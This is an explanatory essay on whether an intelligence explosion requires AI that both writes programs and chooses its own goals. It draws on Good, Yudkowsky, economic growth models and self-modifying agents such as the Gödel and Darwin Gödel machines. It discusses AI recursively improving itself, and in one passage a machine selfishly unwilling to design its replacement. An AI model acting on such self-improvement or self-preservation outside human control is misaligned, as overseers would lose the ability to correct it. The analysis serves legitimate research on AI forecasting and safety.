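# Does an intelligence explosion need a system that writes programs and chooses its own goals?

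## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, with each round making the next faster or larger. The idea goes back to the early years of computing. Researchers have argued ever since about whether such a process could happen, how fast it would run, and what it would need to start.

One view is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress feeds on itself, would require machines to take over both solving problems, which in software means writing programs, and deciding which problems to solve. Machines that do single tasks, however well, only give people better tools on this view. This view seems to have no canonical statement. Its two halves come from different writers, who were often arguing about something else.

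The question is now a practical one. *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic's account of how it uses its own Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. It also reports that Claude is far behind skilled people at choosing goals. If an intelligence explosion needs both abilities, that weakness is holding it back, but if writing programs is enough, much less is holding it back.

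### Good's argument

Most later writers start from a single paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, and he built the paper out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. His reasoning has five steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
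2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make".

Many quotations of Good's paragraph leave out its condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The full paragraph is in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

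The third step is fairly secure. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and the machine is better than people at design, so it can presumably improve on their design. The fourth step needs an assumption that Good doesn't supply, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, a name he takes from the philosopher David Chalmers. The thesis is that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

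Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares an intelligence explosion to the chain reaction in a nuclear pile. Each neutron may split an atom and release more neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each one produces. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. The first pile, in Chicago in December 1942, reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The counterpart of *k* for AI is the return on reinvested thinking, which is how much extra ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. If an amount of work *w* produces an improvement of only log(*w*), reinvesting the gain gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is hardly more, and the sequence soon settles at a limit. Yudkowsky calls this case an "intelligence fizzle". He expects large returns, but he thinks it takes evidence to rule out a fizzle.

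Good's opening definition matters more to the two-part view than any of this. "All the intellectual activities" of a person include deciding what is worth designing, so a machine that meets the definition can both write programs and choose its own goals. The 1965 argument therefore leaves open whether a machine with only one of these capacities would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined that people would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educate it, teach it its own construction, and then "ask it to design a far more economical and larger machine". In this version people set the problem and the machine solves it, at least in the first round. A note to the essay credits Mieczysław Choynowski with suggesting in 1957 that a "problem-putting machine" might be more economical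 than a problem-solving one. The distinction between solving problems and posing them is therefore about as old as the idea of an intelligence explosion, though Good based no argument on it. He did see that a machine with wishes of its own could be selfish and not want to design its replacement, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

### Terms

Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds or improves its successor and the successor does the same, would drive an intelligence explosion. Anthropic uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. Yudkowsky understands self-improvement much more loosely. An AI, or a whole population of AIs, might rewrite its own code, write a new AI from scratch, build a better chip factory or earn money to buy more server time, and all of these count because they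 add problem-solving ability to the system. On this reading, writing programs is one route among several. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) covers only software, and surveys the types of self-improving program and the computational limits on them.

A seed AI is a hypothetical first system able to improve its own design. Yudkowsky wrote in a mailing-list message, *Re: seed AI*, that he had invented the term, and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. A later entry, *Seed AI*, on LessWrong, the website where much of this debate took place, adds that the system rewrites itself without human intervention and would probably start with very little intelligence. A program that can rework itself thoroughly once a person has told it what to improve is therefore a seed AI by Yudkowsky's definition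 but not by LessWrong's. Much of the dispute over the two-part view is about whether that difference matters.

A narrow system does one kind of task, and people decide what to use it for. The standard example is Deep Blue, which played chess against Garry Kasparov and could do nothing else. Yudkowsky contrasts it with a human engineer, who can look at a beehive and a beaver's dam and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. However, a system can do many kinds of task without choosing its own. A present-day coding model has an enormous range but still works mostly on what people give it. An argument about who chooses the problems therefore has to treat it like Deep Blue, even though it is not narrow in the same way.

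The word "singularity" causes some confusion because writers use it differently. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, uses it as another name for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky objects to conflating an explosion with a general economic speed-up, which might happen without any mind smarter than a human one. For example, the economist Robin Hanson has modelled an economy of scanned human brains that doubles in size within months. Thorstad, a philosopher critical of the whole hypothesis, uses "singularity" for a fundamental discontinuity in human history that follows the explosion. His usage is the most convenient, with "explosion" meaning the process and "singularity" meaning the wider upheaval that people expect from it.

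### The two-part claim

In these terms the view comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. An intelligence explosion must run without waiting for people.
2. Improving AI takes both finding methods that solve problems and choosing which problems to solve.
3. Narrow systems leave one or both of these to people.
4. So an intelligence explosion needs machines that do both.

The conclusion depends on some unstated assumptions, though it seems to follow without them. One is that any work left to people would delay the process enough to matter. How far unautomated work limits the whole process is a separate question. Another is that problems must be chosen repeatedly. If a person could choose once ("make the next version better at designing AI") and the choice stayed a good one for fifty rounds, then improving AI would still require choosing a problem, but an explosion could run on machines that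 never chose one. Good's request to his educated machine is a choice of this sort. The argument also leaves out the possibility that several narrow systems could together do both kinds of work.

The conclusion is about what is necessary for an intelligence explosion, whereas Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be sufficient for one. Chalmers's argument has the same form as Good's. A critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes it as a series of steps from AI to AI+ to AI++ (roughly, from human-level machines to better ones to vastly better ones). Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it. The critic complained that Chalmers would not define the three stages.

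Whether an intelligence explosion needs a system that writes programs and chooses its own goals is a separate question from whether such a system is enough to cause one. If a machine had both capacities but its progress stalled because returns shrank, the claim that both are needed could still be true. An explosion, or a convincing route to one, in which machines lacked one of the capacities would refute it.

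Yudkowsky writes that Good's condition "seems sufficient, but far more than necessary". His evidence is natural selection, which produced human intelligence through mutation, recombination and selection, without foresight or any model of the world. Natural selection cannot choose problems or write a computer science paper, yet it produced minds that can. It was very inefficient, searching through 10^30 to 10^40 organisms by a naive estimate. It also could not use the intelligence it produced, such as that of *Homo erectus*, to improve the next round of mutations. Yudkowsky infers that an AI cleverer than natural selection but less clever than human computer scientists might be able to start an explosion, because it could use each improvement at once in its next search. He adds that the evidence is equally consistent with the opposite, that such an AI's improvements would never add up to much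 without an infeasible amount of computing. The example does weaken the idea that a seed AI must match a good researcher in every respect. It is weaker evidence against the need for a system to set its own direction, because nobody has shown that a blind search could do the same job with a feasible amount of computing.

### An AI that does not know what code to write

Perhaps the clearest early expression of the two-part view is a comment in a LessWrong thread about the singularity. The commenter, a sceptic, asked readers to imagine an AI that was great at writing code from formal specifications but did not know enough about the real world to know what code to write. It would be a useful tool, but its owners would still be responsible for solving their problems. The commenter contrasted this with the hope that building a superintelligent AI would be the last job people ever have to do, which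 is the same idea as Good's "last invention".

One participant in the thread objected that nobody was proposing to tackle the physical world with a glorified optimising compiler (a compiler translates code into a form a machine can run); the plan was to build an AI that learns about the world much as a child does. The commenter replied that building such an AI would take the whole world generations, but conceded that the comments so far could not strongly justify that claim. That timescale now looks too long. Anthropic reports that Claude can take a loosely described engineering problem and work out a solution itself, so people have to provide the goal but not the method.

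The other participant who replied pointed out that knowing what code to write requires learning about the world and knowing what you want. The participant saw no fundamental obstacle to the first and thought the second was hardly a problem, since an AI that can represent the world can also represent almost any goal that people give it. This is a good objection, but it is incomplete. Being able to represent a goal is very different from being able to tell which of a hundred possible projects would serve it best, and research groups pay their senior people for the second ability.

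Anthropic raises the same worry against its own evidence. People still choose which problems to work on, and that may be the part that matters most. If so, Claude is a capable assistant that could not drive AI progress on its own. The company replies that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. People scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is now very good at that. Even if Claude never acquired good judgement about research, the company expects each person to steer far more work than before, so progress would keep compounding. That may well be right, but it describes people and machines speeding up together, which Anthropic lists as a different future from one in which AI systems build their own successors.

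### Four things "choosing goals" can mean

The claim that a machine must choose its own goals could mean any of four things, some much easier to believe than others.

The mildest form of choosing goals is picking subgoals, which a system pursues because they serve some other goal. Anthropic describes how the tasks it gives its employees change with experience. At first, somebody else specifies the task, such as fixing an export button that isn't working. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The engineer chooses what to measure, which explanation to test first and when to give up on it, but all of these choices serve a goal that someone else set.

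At the top of the ladder, senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. This is picking problems, or direction-setting, and it is what the two-part claim most naturally refers to. The line between it and picking subgoals is blurry, because next quarter's project is itself a subgoal of whatever the company is trying to achieve. A person who told an AI system to "make the company succeed" would have handed over nearly all the direction-setting. Instructions higher on the ladder leave more undecided. Anyone can see whether the fix to the export button worked, but the results of a quarterly plan may take months to come in, and even then nobody finds out how the rejected plans would have gone.

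A system might also revise the standard of success. Every improvement process needs an evaluator, meaning whatever scores a result as better or worse, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a trained judge or a person. A system can choose its own problems and design its own experiments without controlling the evaluator. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. A fixed standard becomes less useful over many rounds of improvement, because a test that every new system passes cannot show which system is better. Scores on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real bugs in public software, rose from the low single digits to near-perfect in two years. Once a test reaches that point, a person or a system has to write a harder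 one.

Lastly, a system might adopt final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. The two-part claim does not obviously require this. An employee who cares only about the salary can still be excellent at deciding what to build next quarter.

### Which premises are conceptual and which are empirical

Some premises of the two-part claim are true, or nearly true, by definition, so it is easy to mistake a consequence of the definitions for a fact about real AI systems. Yudkowsky writes that "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality." He was objecting to a proposal that a system improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it, increases while the system is isolated. This quantity provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. That doesn't show whether real AI systems will go on to build better ones, because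 they don't need to improve in that sense to do so.

Narrow systems, by definition, leave work to people, but which actual systems are narrow, and for how much longer, is an empirical question. It is also nearly true by definition that improving AI takes both finding methods and choosing problems, because someone or something has to pick a problem before anyone can work on it. How much choosing there is to do, how often it comes up and how hard it is to do well are empirical questions. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work, but we can infer little from that about how much depends on it.

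The premise that an explosion must run without waiting for people could be a definition or a prediction. If it is a definition, no process counts as an explosion while a person still has a part in it. The claim is then safe but uninformative, because it would hold even if AI progress sped up a hundredfold with people still picking the problems. If the premise is a prediction, it means that human participation would stop each round of improvement from making the next one faster or larger. Whether that is true is an empirical question that depends on how much of the work people keep and how long the machines have to wait for them.

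## Why would automating single tasks not be enough?

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, can be used to calculate how much the work left to people limits the speed of research. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and researchers spend 90 of them writing and running programs and 10 deciding what to try. If machines did the first kind of work instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so research would go ten times as fast. In general, automating a share p of the work multiplies total speed by at most 1/(1−p). Automating half of the work can at most double the speed, while automating 99% can multiply it by up to 100.

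Most of this gain comes long before programming is instant. The project takes 19 days when programming is ten times as fast, and just under 11 days when programming is a hundred times as fast. Any further speedup in programming saves less than a day.

Anthropic's staff already produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and they come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. The Stanford economist Charles Jones gives an example closer to the two-part claim in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

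A tenfold speed-up would let a laboratory do ten years of research in one. But it would happen only once, so it would not be an explosion. Improving the machines further would make almost no difference, because the work people still do would already take up nearly all of the time.

### Three kinds of automation

Economists describe research that builds on itself with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = R·A^φ

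A is the level of AI technology, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next discovery. In an example with φ = 0.5, A starts at 1 and time t is in arbitrary units. If a fixed number of people do all the research, R stays at 1 and A follows (1 + t/2)². A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls from the start because new ideas get harder to find. When AI contributes to research, R depends on A.

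Under full automation, machines do all of the research, so R = A. The equation becomes dA/dt = A^1.5, with solution A = 1/(1 − t/2)². At t = 2 the denominator reaches zero and A becomes infinite. No real technology can do that, so the result means growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

If people keep a fixed 10% of the work and machines cannot make up for them, the human part always takes 0.1 of the original time and the machine part takes 0.9/A, so R = 1/(0.1 + 0.9/A). This is Amdahl's law with machines that keep improving. R stays below 10, and A does not become infinite in finite time. A's growth rate rises at first, peaks at A = 9, when the machine part takes as long as the human part, and falls back to its starting value by A = 81.

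If people keep 10% of the work but extra machine effort can partly make up for scarce human effort, then R = A^0.9. This gives dA/dt = A^1.4, so A becomes infinite at t = 2.5. The human share delays the explosion by a quarter compared with full automation, but does not prevent it.

| Level of A at time t | t = 1 | t = 1.5 | t = 2 | t = 2.5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 | 5.1 | 36 |
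| Full automation | 4 | 16 | infinite | – | – |
| Fixed human tenth | 3.4 | 7.6 | 17 | 36 | about 1,800 |
| Human tenth, partly replaceable | 3.6 | 9.9 | 56 | infinite | – |

At t = 1, the three kinds of automation look much the same, and all are well ahead of people working alone. So a laboratory that measured its own acceleration then would learn very little about whether an intelligence explosion was coming.

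### How easily machines can make up for people

In this model, whether the human tenth prevents an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0, extra machine effort adds nothing without a matching increase in human effort. The formula for the fixed human tenth has an elasticity of 0.5, and R = A^0.9 has an elasticity of 1.

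If the elasticity σ is below 1 and the human share of the work stays fixed, research effort has a ceiling, but the ceiling can be very high. When people do a tenth of the work, it is 10^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting level, which is about 2.7 times at an elasticity of 0.3, 10 at 0.5, 1,000 at 0.75 and a billion at 0.9. In this model, the claim that an explosion needs machines to do everything is false at an elasticity of 1. At 0.9 the claim is true but makes little practical difference, because a billionfold rise in research effort would look like an explosion to anyone living through it.

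In research, more problem-solving can make up for a shortage of good choices to some extent. A group with poor judgement about which of a hundred projects to pursue could try all hundred and keep whichever worked. Trying everything can easily replace judgement when each trial takes little time and computing power, but not when each one takes a month on thousands of chips.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work through the general case. They treat research as a large set of tasks, each of which falls to either people or machines, and ask what happens when machines take over some more of them and then automation stops. If the elasticity between tasks is below 1 and ideas are getting harder to find, research output moves up to a higher level but its long-run growth rate doesn't change. At exactly 1, the long-run growth rate rises, and automating enough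 of the tasks, though not all, can lead to infinite output in finite time. (Jones later marked a step in the published proof as wrong, and the economist Phil Trammell supplied a correct one.)

If the elasticity is above 1, growth explodes under fairly general conditions without any further automation, because researchers are no longer a necessary input. This is one reason Aghion and his co-authors take an elasticity below 1 as the natural case. Their inference is reasonable for machines that could not think, but weaker for machines that can try a hundred projects by themselves.

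### Weak links

Charles Jones has since developed the argument under the name of "weak links", meaning tasks that limit the whole because nothing else can substitute for them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of spending, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), which matches Amdahl's law when the elasticity σ is 0.5. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% at that elasticity. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which infinite productivity at cognitive work worth a third of the economy would raise output by less than 20%.

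They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with the machines at already automated tasks improving as they did. On this account, growth came mostly from automating new tasks, because better machines at the old tasks soon stopped helping.

The estimate is fragile, though. Jones and Tonetti had no direct record of which tasks businesses automated in which year, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate this, which they call a "heroic measurement". They calculate that machines in private business improve faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year, but this lower bound would drop to 0.1 if the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported. The elasticity of 0.3 also describes an economy that includes nursing, farming and house repairs. AI research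 involves a much narrower range of tasks, which might substitute for each other more easily.

### Diminishing returns

Removing the human bottleneck does not guarantee an explosion. In the growth model, full automation produces one only if φ is above zero. With φ = −0.5, fully automated research gives dA/dt = A^0.5, the same slow path the table shows for people working alone. This is another form of Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle".

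Aghion and his co-authors compare the search for ideas to fishing. AI might be a far better fisherman, but "it would not change what is in the pond." They allow that AI could escape one cause of slower progress. Human researchers have to learn more and more before they reach the edge of their field, and a machine might absorb all that knowledge. Tasks that physics makes hard to improve are a separate limit. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not sped up.

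AI research has already used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two, removing duplicated text from training data and correcting a poor balance between model size and the amount of data. Nobody can make either discovery again. This doesn't count against the two-part claim, which is only about what an explosion needs.

### Compute limits

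Researchers need computing power to test ideas about AI, because they have to train and run models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) imagine an AI that perfectly replaces human researchers, and so can presumably both write programs and choose its own goals, while the supply of chips stays fixed. Whether an explosion is plausible now depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing. If it is above 1, an explosion is plausible. If it is below 1, an explosion would require φ to be above 1, but then human researchers could have started one without any AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

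Whitfill and Wu then try to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period. If companies responded by buying far more computing per employee, the two inputs probably substitute well for each other. This approach gives an elasticity of 2.58. However, the largest models also grew, and researchers often have to test an idea near the scale at which they will use it. The price of a single experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. Allowing for this lowers their estimate to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

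One estimate makes an explosion plausible, and the other nearly rules it out. There is some reason to prefer the lower one, because allowing for the size of models changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw computing were the right input to measure. But the data are poor. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

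Choosing the right research direction also matters more when compute is limited. Whitfill and Wu point out that thinking could substitute for computing through careful design and selection of experiments. A laboratory can try all hundred projects only if it has chips to spare. The scarcer the chips, the more an automated laboratory loses by choosing badly, which strengthens the case that it needs good judgement from some source.

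The usual reply is that the supply of chips need not stay fixed, since AI could also help to design and make them. The research organisation Forethought considers three feedback loops that could follow once AI research is automated. It judges that the software loop has about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such loops formally. In one simple simulation, with software research fully automated and other sectors only 5% automated, growth becomes infinite within six years.

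Chip factories and power stations take years to build, though, and people can refuse to have them nearby. Local opposition in the United States ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Estimates for AI research

The fullest attempt to bring these factors together is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), in which Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing stopped growing. AI research could pass this test with people still involved, as long as their number didn't have to grow. If it passed while people still chose the problems, that would be evidence against the strict version of the two-part claim.

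Their calculation multiplies three quantities:

1. *How much progress research effort buys.* The efficiency of AI algorithms roughly tripled each year, and so did the staff and computing that went into research. A given percentage increase in effort therefore buys about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
2. *How much more capable this makes the models.* A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.
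3. *How much research effort a more capable model adds.* This is the great unknown.

Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product is above 1. Given the first two values, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

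The economists estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive when models had gained 16 points since early 2025, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and his colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure would be even lower.

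But 9% is an average, and they believe the return is rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, for example, it would be 19% per point and pass the test. The estimate is reasonable evidence that AI research was below the threshold on average over that period, but much weaker evidence about the most recent models. In a note on the work published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

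Cunningham and his colleagues also show how automating single tasks could produce what they call a "growth spurt". Suppose an AI system needs two algorithms, and its total computation is the sum of what each uses. AI is good at improving one of them but can't help with the other. Progress accelerates for a while, then stalls once the unimproved algorithm accounts for nearly all of the computation. The arithmetic is the same as for the fixed human tenth. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least with new model designs, which take many resources to test. A spurt can also end because there is little left to gain. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

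### Acceleration without research taste

We can use these models to test Anthropic's claim that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired good research judgement. Under Amdahl's law, the total speed-up would be limited to about 11 times if humans still did 9% of the work, the top of the company's single-digit range, and to 100 times if they did 1%, though either speed-up would transform the company.

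In the growth model with a fixed human share of 5%, each improvement makes the next one come faster until A reaches 19, when growth is about 2.3 times as fast as at the start. Growth then slows because people are taking up more than half of the time. So Anthropic's claim is right for a while, and perhaps for long enough to matter a great deal. The acceleration would continue only if the human share shrank, machines became able to make up for human choices, or the company kept adding people and chips.

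Thomas Kwa of METR forecasts rapid automation of AI research without an intelligence explosion. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the deliberately cautious assumptions that machines never automate all of AI research and cannot make up for people at the tasks that remain. Kwa puts the automated share at between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. His typical simulation still passes 99% automation in 2032, and most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. These results appear to support Anthropic strongly, but Kwa's assumptions rule out an explosion, because progress cannot outpace exponential growth unless its inputs do too. The number of researchers and the supply of computing both keep growing, but the model takes that growth as given.

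The support is weaker than it looks, because Kwa counts the early forms of research taste as part of the planning that goes into programming, which machines gradually take over. He leaves out the more advanced forms, so the share of work left to people shrinks towards zero. If people permanently kept 5% of the work because machines could not learn to choose problems, automation would never make human researchers more than 20 times as productive. Kwa has shown that enormous acceleration is possible without full automation, but not that it is possible if people always set the direction.

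### If the human share keeps shrinking

The bottleneck argument is strongest if the human share of the work stays fixed. In practice, that share might fall from 10% this year to 5% next year and 1% a few years later. The result would depend on what causes the decline.

Aghion and his co-authors find that growth is exponential if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. A fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the effort behind each one keeps rising. Progress is faster than it would be without automation, but it does not explode.

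If the human share instead falls because the technology improves, automation speeds up as A grows, and an explosion becomes possible again. In the growth model with φ = 0.5, an explosion happens if the human share falls faster than 1/√A. A hundredfold improvement in AI would therefore have to cut the human share to less than a tenth of its earlier level. People would still do some of the work until the explosion.

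Tadepalli turns this into conditions he can compare with data. AI has to become capable of a larger share of research tasks and also more efficient, so that the same chips can do more research. Greater capability alone spreads those chips over more tasks, while the tasks that people still do limit progress if only efficiency improves. Each kind of progress needs a return above 1, meaning that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles what that kind of progress contributes. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. With the uncertainty included, an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of them. He leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, so compute limits could still prevent an explosion that his model allows.

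On these numbers, people are not the main obstacle. But Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. People chose those tasks and timed skilled workers doing them. The results are evidence that machines are quickly taking over problems that people have set, but not that the work of choosing problems is shrinking at the same rate. Tadepalli also models all research tasks as part of one smooth trend.

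If choosing problems could not be automated, and people kept 5% of the tasks forever, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy would eventually slow to the rate at which people themselves improve. That could take a long time. In their simulation based on past automation across American business, the futures with and without permanent human tasks are indistinguishable for 75 years. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

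For AI research, the ceiling might also be too high to matter much. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61 and assumes that people can move to the tasks machines cannot do. If 5% of tasks always require humans, his formula gives a ceiling of about 2,000 times the research effort the same people could manage alone. Reaching it would require chips and efficiency gains to supply enough machine labour.

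## How could a program that writes programs improve itself?

Programming is an obvious place to start if machines are to take over AI research, because a program can express any method that someone can state exactly. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that could carry out any step-by-step procedure, given the right instructions, and ordinary programming languages such as Python are just as general. A system that can write any program can therefore write down any better way of building AI, but it still has to find one, and being able to write any program doesn't make that easy.

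An AI system is itself partly a program. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent as a pair (θ, Σ). θ is the parameters of a language model, the billions of numbers set during training. Σ is the scaffold, the prompts, memory, tools and control logic that govern how the agent uses the model. An agent can read and edit its scaffold like any other text and run the new version a moment later.

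The parameters are harder to improve because training sets them, and nobody knows how to make a model much better by editing them directly. An agent could rewrite the program that trains the model, but the new program would need training data and a lot of computing power, and the agent would have to run experiments to find out whether the resulting model was better. Writing code faster would not speed up these steps unless the new code made training more efficient.

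### Yudkowsky's case for seed AI

In ordinary engineering, the thing that makes improvements is separate from the thing being improved. Yampolskiy reports that Yudkowsky calls this non-recursive optimisation. A seed AI would be different because it would also improve its own ability to find improvements. For example, an AI that became better at finding flaws in programs would find more flaws in its own program, including the part that looks for flaws. Yudkowsky calls this a cycle, meaning that one improvement leads to another, which then helps the process that produced the first.

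Human progress has built on itself to some extent, since writing and the scientific method made later discoveries easier. But people cannot rewrite their own brains. Yampolskiy lists advantages software would have over human programmers. It could copy itself instantly, work without rest, absorb every published result and edit its source code far more quickly than anyone can edit DNA.

A program can repeatedly improve its own code and still stop getting better. Yampolskiy's example is a supercompiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. A faster supercompiler finds the same improvements as before, only sooner. Yudkowsky's argument depends on each version finding improvements that the previous version would have missed.

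Yampolskiy separates three levels of change a program can make to itself. Self-modification changes a program's code without making the program better, as some viruses do to avoid detection. Self-improvement tunes a program within its existing design, and usually runs into diminishing returns. Recursive self-improvement, in his strict sense, can repeatedly replace the design with a fundamentally better one. In 2015 he knew of no software at this last level.

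### The Gödel machine

The most exact design for such a program comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It works like this:

1. People load the machine with a program for doing its task, which can be quite a poor one. They add axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself and whatever they know about the environment, along with a utility function *u* that scores how well things go.
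2. Part of the program, the proof searcher, works through possible rewrites and possible proofs about them.
3. It looks for a proof that *u*(switch to this rewrite now) > *u*(keep running the present program).
4. When it finds one, the machine switches. The rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the utility of keeping the present program. Keeping it means continuing to search, so this utility already includes any better rewrite that the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that the rewrite is better than waiting, as well as better than the present program. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the utility function and the axioms. The machine also doesn't need a separate program to improve the improver, because a valid proof must account for all the later rewrites that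 this one would lead to.

The machine doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. It might easily prove, for instance, that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the few moments the change would take. A machine that expected to run for 100 years might also prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware.

Proofs of this kind are rarely available, partly for logical reasons. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether any given program has a particular non-trivial property, such as computing a certain function. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns infinite classes of programs, whereas a real machine faces only a limited number of cases in its lifetime.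 That seems right, since mathematicians regularly prove useful things about particular programs.

The practical difficulty is much worse. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help, or it might confuse a model whose training didn't prepare it for such a tool. To prove which, the machine would need axioms describing how a model with billions of parameters responds to the tool and which bugs its users will report. Nobody has such axioms, so the machine would be limited mostly to changes like the faster subroutine, whose benefit hardly depends on the outside world.

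How a Gödel machine changes itself depends on its utility function. If reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, its best rewrite may be to delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber calls such environments uninteresting, but they show that a perfect self-improver becomes more intelligent only if its goal rewards intelligence. The machine can also change the utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one, so the standard that people wrote at the start governs every later change.

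### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and their co-authors replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with a single agent. The agent consists of a language model, one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round has five steps:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
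2. The parent studies the records of its own attempts at a benchmark and proposes a feature to add to itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and then more if it does well.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were sensible and ordinary. The original agent could only view or replace whole files, but later versions could view particular lines and replace particular strings. They also made several attempts at each task and used a model to choose the best one.

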